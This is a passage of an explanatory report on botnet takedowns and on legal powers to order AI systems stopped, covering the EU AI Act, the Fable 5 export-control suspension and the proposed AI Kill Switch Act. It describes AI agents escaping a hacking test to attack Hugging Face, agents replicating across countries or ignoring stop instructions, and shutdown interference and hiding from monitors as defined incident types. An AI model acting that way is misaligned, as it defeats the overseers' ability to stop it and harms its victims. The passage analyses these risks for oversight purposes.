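A takedown starts with mapping the network. German investigators began working on Emotet in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). An early lead came from a server in Brazil that delivered malware, according to slides by Bertram, from the Frankfurt prosecutors' cybercrime office. The server's logs were open to anyone, and they pointed to a machine in Germany that Emotet relied on. Investigators eventually found several hundred servers around the world. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) explains that some controlled infected computers, while others spread the malware or helped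 the network survive a takedown.

To seize a server in Lithuania, German police need the authorities there to act under Lithuanian law, and the same is true in every other country with a server. Eurojust, which helps prosecutors cooperate across borders, and Europol, which does the same for police, coordinated authorities in eight countries.

The seizures have to happen at nearly the same time, because an operator with one working server may be able to direct the bots to new ones. Suppose a botnet has *n* servers, any of which could do this, and police have a probability *q* of seizing each one. If the seizures are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

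1 − *q*ⁿ.

With 200 servers and a 99% chance of seizing each, the chance of missing at least one is about 87%.

In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Infected computers downloaded it during an update that the criminals had programmed. The file stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers but left any other malware in place. On 25 April, a file from the German police uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. by each computer's clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

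The last step is to notify owners. The FBI told more than 20 American hosts that criminals had compromised over 45 of their IP addresses, and alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds of others. Even after such a large police operation, much of the clean-up depended on hosts reading these notices. Austria's incident-response team was still helping with the clean-up in March, according to nic.at's *CERT.at provides support after Emotet takedown* (2021).

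### What other operations achieved

| Operation | Main method | Size | Countries | Known preparation | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Take over servers, then uninstall the malware | About 1.6 million computers | 8 | About 29 months | Back after ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Redirect bots and uninstall the malware | Over 700,000 computers | 7 | Not stated | Its operators allegedly continued by other means |
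| Endgame, first round, May 2024 | Seize servers and domains; arrest suspects | Over 100 servers, 1,300 domains | 7 | Not stated | Further rounds up to November 2026 |
| Endgame, June 2026 | Police seizures and a Microsoft court order | 326 servers, 142 domains | 6 | Not stated | Police hit one of the targets again in November |
| Sality, August 2026 | Corrupt the bots' lists of other bots | Over 15,000 computers | 4 | Europol involved since 2017 | Malware already installed stays active |

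The Emotet botnet returned even though the police had removed it from infected computers, which The Record described as surprising in *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found that machines infected with Trickbot, a different botnet, had begun installing Emotet. Trickbot had survived a disruption attempt in October 2020, in which Microsoft used a US court order. Emotet's operators could therefore rebuild through a network that the police hadn't taken down.

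To take down Qakbot, the FBI got into the criminals' control panel and instructed infected machines to download an uninstaller. Some 700,000 computers appeared to have been infected, but Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the authorities removed the malware from tens of thousands. The takedown did not stop the group. Lyons, writing for The Register, reported that the botnet was back three months later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* instead describes a change of method, alleging that as recently as January 2025 the group flooded employees of target companies with spam, then tricked them into granting access to their computers.

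The police behind Operation Endgame strike repeatedly because they don't expect one strike to be enough. Seven countries took part in the first round, on 28 and 29 May 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024). It led to ten arrest warrants and four arrests, according to it-daily's *10 international arrest warrants, 4 arrests*. In June 2026, police and companies hit StealC, a program that steals passwords, and two other kinds of malware, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). Five months later, StealC lost another 102 servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The criminals may have rebuilt, or investigators may have found servers they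 had missed.

Microsoft used civil law in its part of the June operation. As an injured company, it can sue the people behind the malware, even without knowing their names, and ask a judge to order the domains and servers disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026) reports that Microsoft disrupted more than 200 command servers. Microsoft also used AI to analyse the malware, which cut tasks that took hours or days to minutes. The analysis showed that two separate programs used the same infrastructure, so Microsoft's lawyers could treat them as one conspiracy.

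A court order for a list of domains doesn't cover domains that criminals create later. In May 2025, Microsoft took action against 2,300 domains linked to LummaC2, another password stealer, while the U.S. Department of Justice seized two. The criminals quickly set up three replacements, and the government seized those a day later. Even so, the security company Trend Micro reported in July that LummaC2's activity had largely recovered.

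The newest operations also cover household devices. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets with more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras, according to Krebs on Security (2026). One was Kimwolf, the Android botnet mentioned earlier. The same month, American authorities seized a few dozen domains belonging to SocksEscort, which sold access to hacked home routers as proxies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*. If the clinic's flood came through such a proxy, a complaint to the proxy company would be useless.

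Bots in the Sality botnet passed instructions to each other, so, as The Record explains, there was no single command server to redirect them from. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company cut them off anyway. Every bot kept a list of other bots, checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, and accepted any machine that answered correctly. CrowdStrike made the bots drop the real entries from their lists and inserted its own sinkholes. It couldn't contact the many bots behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole.

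Sality's bots checked that new malware carried the operator's cryptographic signature, which may be why CrowdStrike isolated them instead of sending an uninstaller. Sality once gave its operator access to up to a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), and Europol had worked on the case for nine years. The number of infected machines had already fallen far before the takedown, so the takedown did not cause most of the decline.

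### Sending commands to innocent people's machines

An uninstaller runs on a victim's computer, and the victim usually doesn't know about the infection and hasn't agreed to the removal. American investigators therefore ask a court first. Since a 2016 rule change, one judge can approve a remote search of hijacked computers spread across five or more of the country's judicial districts. The FBI had court approval when it removed Qakbot, and when it removed Snake, a Russian spying program, in May 2023.

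Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the rule change, partly because a single warrant could cover huge numbers of innocent people. A judge can't consider 200,000 computers individually, and one of them may run a laboratory instrument that an unexpected command would crash. Owners also can't object beforehand, since a public warning would tip off the criminals.

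The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives the usual answer to these concerns, which is that the FBI acted only on what the criminals had installed and didn't read or change the owners' own information. This limit makes the intrusion much smaller, but it also leaves other malware behind, and an owner who hears that the FBI has cleaned the computer may wrongly think it is safe.

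The legal position is weaker abroad. The FBI's servers sent the uninstaller to computers "in the United States and elsewhere", but an American warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over a computer in Brazil. Partner countries can approve the action on their own territory, but only seven countries took part in the Qakbot operation, and the infected machines were spread around the world. If governments accept the FBI removing malware from computers in their countries, they may find it harder to object when another country's police send a less welcome command.

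Leaving the malware in place is also harmful, because criminals use infected machines to attack other people. The broadband trial showed that emailing the owners isn't a reliable alternative. Removal is easiest to justify when the command is narrow and well tested, a court has reviewed it, and the authorities tell owners afterwards what they did. Dutch police met the last condition in June 2026, when they fixed weaknesses in hacked WordPress websites and notified the owners.

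### Bulletproof hosts

The clinic's report would also fail if the server belonged to a *bulletproof host*, a hosting company that knowingly ignores abuse reports and sells that as a service. Such a company may own few machines and rent servers and IP addresses from ordinary hosts through resellers, using a different shell company for each contract. The clinic might look up the server's IP address and find a British company with a mailing address and no staff. If the ordinary host cancels that contract, another shell company can sign a new one.

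Bulletproof hosts can also move whole blocks of addresses between networks. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and other networks use these announcements to route traffic. When a bulletproof host loses one network, it can arrange for another to announce the same block, so its customers keep their addresses.

In 2025 the United States sanctioned three Russian bulletproof hosts: Zservers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. Britain and Australia also sanctioned Zservers and Media Land. Sanctions freeze a host's assets in those countries and forbid most business with it, so banks and network companies that serve it risk penalties.

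The effect of the sanctions depended on whether police also acted. Within days of the Zservers sanctions, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. Aeza's servers kept running after it was sanctioned, and the security company Silent Push reported that Aeza began moving addresses that same month to a network belonging to Hypercore, a British company. The US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore in November, more than four months after it sanctioned Aeza.

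Disconnecting a host works faster. In November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian host whose customers ran the command servers of several large spam botnets. The companies acted after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost immediately. A few days later, McColo briefly reconnected through another network, and some of the criminals used that time to move their operations. By the following spring, Google's email security service was measuring as much spam as before.

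The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published guidance on bulletproof hosting in November 2025. It recommends that internet providers share lists of malicious addresses, filter traffic from them and check new customers more carefully. The guidance warns against filtering too broadly, because bulletproof hosts use addresses close to those of legitimate customers. It is voluntary, and its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the Media Land sanctions, which were announced on the same day.

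The clinic's web company can look up which networks carry the host's traffic and send them the report without waiting for sanctions. One of those networks could block traffic from the man's server to the clinic without deciding whether to disconnect the whole host. The clinic shouldn't send its contact details to a bulletproof host, which may pass them to the customer.

### Which lessons apply to agents

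Some agents have something like a command server. If hundreds of copies use one account with a model provider, closing that account cuts them all off from the model. If they depend on a large model running on rented *accelerators* (specialised AI chips), the company renting out the chips can also cut them off. The small copies in Anthropic's replication test had this weakness.

An agent with its own model on each machine is harder to stop than Sality because it can still plan its next step when isolated. An isolated Sality bot can't receive new malware or targets, so it can do little beyond what it was already doing. Cutting an agent off from its operator could also make things worse, since the operator could no longer tell it to stop.

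A sinkhole is also less useful against AI agents than against bots. Investigators could take over a website where agents exchange messages and post an instruction to stop. A bot follows any command that passes its checks, but an agent might treat the instruction as a trick and carry on. If agents did obey such instructions, an impostor could use the same method to stop harmless ones.

Removing an agent safely would be harder than removing Qakbot was for the FBI. Investigators can test an uninstaller for malware because they know which files the malware leaves behind. But an agent on the architect's server might have written its own scripts, changed her drawings and saved notes among her documents. She might also have installed the same open-weight model for her own work. An uninstaller couldn't safely separate the agent's files from hers, so it would be better to block the agent's traffic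 and let her decide what to delete.

Investigations can take much longer than attacks. The Emotet investigation took about 29 months. Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets* describes a 35-second attack by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, and CrowdStrike found that Sality's operator once uploaded an attack program seconds after creating it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for less than 58 hours. The agent in Air and colleagues' experiment reached three more countries in under three hours, while just getting hold of the right authority in each country could take much longer.

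Botnet investigators spend a long time preparing partly because they want to identify the criminals and seize everything at once. The clinic only needs the flood to end, so its host should block the traffic immediately, even if that warns the operator, while investigators look for other copies of the agent. The investigators should still find as many of the agent's accounts and servers as they can before closing the rest, since an agent that loses one may move to another.

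Much of the preparation could happen before there is an agent to stop. Before the Sality takedown, the partners held weekly calls. The US government seized LummaC2's replacement domains within a day because it already had a case, evidence and a judge familiar with the case. National incident-response teams could agree in advance on whom to call at each large host and model provider, what evidence to send, and which restrictions each country's law allows. A team with those arrangements might trace an agent's copies across several countries in hours, provided that the companies responded promptly.

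## When authorities can order an AI system stopped

If the man's host and the networks behind it ignore the clinic, the clinic can turn to someone with the power to give orders, such as a court. The clinic's phone number is British, and English judges can grant an urgent injunction before the other side has replied. They have done so against unidentified hackers, and they can order a host to identify its customer. The clinic would need a lawyer and a judge with time that day. It would usually also have to promise to compensate the man if the injunction turned out to be a mistake. That promise discourages false complaints, but it is a lot to ask of a small clinic that has lost one morning's bookings.

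Complaining to a regulator costs much less, but lawmakers wrote most AI laws for products and models with many users. The person who complains also has little influence over whether or when the regulator acts.

### Complaints and withdrawals under the EU's AI Act

Suppose the clinic were in Dublin. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a *market surveillance authority*, a national body that checks products on sale. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. The clinic could complain without being anyone's customer, and it would keep any other legal remedies. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the clinic to a decision.

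Article 79, which has applied since the same date, gives authorities the power to stop a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do this, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own national market.

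Other EU governments and the European Commission then have three months to object to the ban, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority issues an order, but the authority can skip this in an emergency. The company can also challenge the order in a national court.

The 15 working days start only after the evaluation, which has no deadline. This timetable suits a product recall but is far too slow for stopping an AI agent that began causing harm hours ago.

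The clinic's complaint would probably fail for other reasons too. Recital 157, an explanatory passage reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes the procedure as one for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. A booking agent is unlikely to be any of these, and the main high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 and August 2028 anyway. The Act's duties for people who use AI systems also don't cover purely personal use, such as the man's. The authority could investigate a company that sold him the agent program, but an order to withdraw the program would affect all of that company's customers.

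The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request that the provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

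These powers have also applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The clinic can write to the Commission, but only companies that build products on a provider's model have the formal right to complain about that provider. No authority appears to have publicly ordered a withdrawal under Article 79 or Article 93 by early December 2026. Both powers were then only four months old, so the lack of orders is weak evidence of how authorities will use them.

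### Orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

European authorities had already stopped AI services under data protection law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes the Garante had asked for.

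The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Consumer groups complained in late January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

Data protection law also gives complainants a stronger position than Article 85 does. If an authority doesn't handle a complaint or report on its progress within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. This would help a patient whose records an agent had copied, but it would help much less with a flood of page loads, which has little to do with anyone's personal data.

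In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to xAI and to X, the social network where Grok operates, and complained that their answers relied mainly on users reporting harm. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on 1 February. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop, but such a letter isn't a court order. British and EU regulators opened investigations.

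These national blocks only cut off users in one country. They gave a Malaysian woman little protection against someone abroad who wanted to alter her photograph. The clinic has the same problem, because it is a victim of the agent and not a user of the model. If Italy blocked a model, an agent running in Ireland could still use that model to flood a clinic in Rome.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to handle complaints and allow authorities to order services suspended. A provider must offer an easy way to complain, publish how it handles complaints and how long it takes, and tell people the outcome. It must accept complaints from the public, so a victim doesn't need an account. Users can also complain to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn it and set a deadline for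 fixing the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The provider can seek administrative review or sue.

The measures require providers to answer outsiders by a published deadline, which is close to what the clinic needs, though each provider chooses its own deadline. The measures cover services that generate content, such as text and images, for the public in mainland China, so they may not apply to a flood of page loads.

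### Why the US government had Claude Fable 5 suspended

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop two AI models worldwide, although there was no known victim. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud business, which offered the models, to cut off "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC.

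The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that keep a model from helping with things like hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated one. Press reports named Amazon as the partner. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and ordered the suspension only after the company refused.

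Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm.

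The two accounts give the same reason for the government's action but differ on whether the danger justified it. The public can't easily judge, because the government didn't publish its evidence. The later settlement doesn't show who was right either, since Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to get its models back whatever it thought of the order.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

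It isn't clear that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet barred foreign nationals from every country. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not its parameters or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing services as outside these controls. The government might reply that foreign companies can obtain part of the technology by training their own models on Fable's answers, but the essay finds that argument weak.

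Anthropic had few ways to appeal because export control law rules out most of the usual court review of agency decisions. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but the government began to relax the order before any public ruling. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited number of trusted users, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

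In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, DW reported. The episode shows that a government can get a model switched off within hours if the model runs on its developer's servers. But the warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and a physiotherapy clinic couldn't expect the same attention.

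### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power specifically to order AI systems stopped, and give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The details below come from a draft dated 13 July.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company offers the system to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined $500 million or more from it in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions every year. The bill wouldn't cover systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

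Each company covered would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. CISA would have to consider requiring a range of milder measures too, such as slowing a model, removing one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a *covered incident* after becoming aware of it. The bill defines four kinds:

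- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour the developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

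Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, they could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, which is useful because a company can mistakenly believe it has stopped everything. OpenAI made this mistake after the attack on Hugging Face, when it overlooked a model version that was still in use.

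The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could therefore be offline for a week before it got an answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue.

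In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for the bill. But the draft predates the public disclosure of the attack and might not cover it. All four kinds of covered incident exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured hacking test.

Government lawyers could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could say that the exclusion still applied. They might add that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, so an unreleased model falls outside it. Congress could fix the problem with the exclusion by limiting it to effects that stay inside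 the test environment.

Even with that change, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, which was over by 13 July. OpenAI didn't discover its connection to the attack until 20 July, and if the reporting period had started that day, it would have had until 4 August to report. The government could still have used an order to ensure that OpenAI's remaining runs had stopped, and an inspection might have found the forgotten version sooner.

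The bill gives victims no way to complain. Hugging Face could have written to CISA, as anyone can, but CISA wouldn't have had to answer or investigate. The bill would also exempt companies' non-public reports from freedom of information laws, so Hugging Face couldn't have used those laws to find out what OpenAI had told the government. The clinic would benefit indirectly because a large model provider would have to be able to suspend a single account, though the provider wouldn't have to do so when the clinic asked.

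The bill hadn't become law by December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so a member would have to introduce it again.

### California's reporting line and proposed shutdown power

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report *critical safety incidents*, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

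The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes physical injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a *catastrophic risk* (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The clinic's flood doesn't qualify, and the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't unless it met the test for deception. The office can't order anyone to stop a model either.

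In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would stifle innovation and because smaller, exempt models could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). Lawmakers later left such a requirement out of SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of that bill, developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

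Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order that gave experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order didn't require companies to install a kill switch. On 18 November he released the experts' proposals. One would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

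Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut down their models, and they would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. Legislators could start proposing bills on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

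The experts considered only catastrophic risks, so their proposals wouldn't help the clinic unless lawmakers extended them. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold the company responsible for attacks by its agents, and victims of smaller attacks may gain more from that lawsuit. If the state wins, companies might take outsiders' complaints more seriously because ignoring them could be expensive.

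| Power | Status in December 2026 | Who can complain | What triggers an order | Who must obey | How fast | How to appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Law | Anyone | A system that breaks the Act and endangers people | The company responsible for the system | Up to 15 working days after an evaluation | National courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Formally, companies that build on the model | Broken duties or a serious systemic risk | Model provider | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
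| EU data protection law | Law | People whose data is involved | Unlawful use of personal data | Whoever decides how the data is used | Can be immediate | National courts |
| China's 2023 measures | Law | Users, to the authorities; the public, to the provider | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Service provider | The authority decides | Administrative review or courts |
| US export controls | Law, but its reach over model access is disputed | No formal route | A national security concern | The company that receives the letter | Immediate | Very limited |
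| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | No route | A covered incident | Large AI companies | "As soon as practicable" | The Secretary, then a federal court |
| California SB 53 | Law | Anyone can report a critical incident | No power to order a stop | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California shutdown power | Recommendation | Not settled | An emergency in which a company won't act | Developers of large AI systems | Immediate | Not settled |

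### Objections to government stop powers

Supporters of a government kill switch worry partly about the same delay the clinic faces. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. An official with legal authority and a contact list could be much quicker. Critics object mainly to how governments would use the power.

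One objection is that an order may stop the wrong system. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. An order to the man's model provider could leave a script running on his server or cut off every other customer, and with an open-weight model there might be no provider to order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* calls a legal switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control".

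The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this by requiring companies to be able to suspend a single account. But it doesn't cover an ordinary host, the company best placed to stop the clinic's flood. To help people in the clinic's position, a government would need power over hosts too, at least for narrow measures such as blocking traffic to one website.

Another objection is that officials could use the power against companies they dislike. The Fable order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and TechRound reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but outsiders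 could not rule it out because the evidence and the letter were secret. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had.

Even Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, and Rozenshtein also argues that Congress should set standards. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on a secret letter because the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress and a court could review it. The Act probably would not have allowed the Fable order, because a demonstrated jailbreak isn't a covered incident. Anyone who thinks the government was right about Fable will see that as a weakness in the bill.

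The rule that an appeal doesn't pause an order is harder to assess. It prevents a company from keeping a dangerous system running just by filing a petition, but a government could use it to keep a harmless system offline for at least a week, which might be long enough to disrupt a product launch or an election campaign. A shorter deadline for an independent judge would reduce that risk without making it much easier for companies to keep dangerous systems running.

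The third objection is that stopping a model harms the people who depend on it. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the Fable order hurt the people who defend computer systems, although the government meant to stop attackers. These defenders had no warning and no time to switch to something else. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable.

Shutting down a model can be expensive even if each user loses little. If, hypothetically, 100 million users each lost 10 cents' worth of work a day while a model was offline, they would lose $10 million a day in total. They would lose it whether or not the danger was real, so if there were a 10% chance that it was, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if the danger would do more than $100 million of harm a day. A jailbreak that helped criminals disable hospitals could easily do that much harm, but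 one that found a few known flaws could not. The AI Kill Switch Act would require CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would be dangerous. An attacker who gained control of one could shut down a model that hospitals or banks relied on. But companies that run their own models can already cut off access, as Anthropic did in June, so a law would mainly add an official who can order them to do it. An attacker might find it easier to impersonate that official than to break into the switch. Governments and model providers would therefore have to agree beforehand on how a company can quickly confirm that an order is real.
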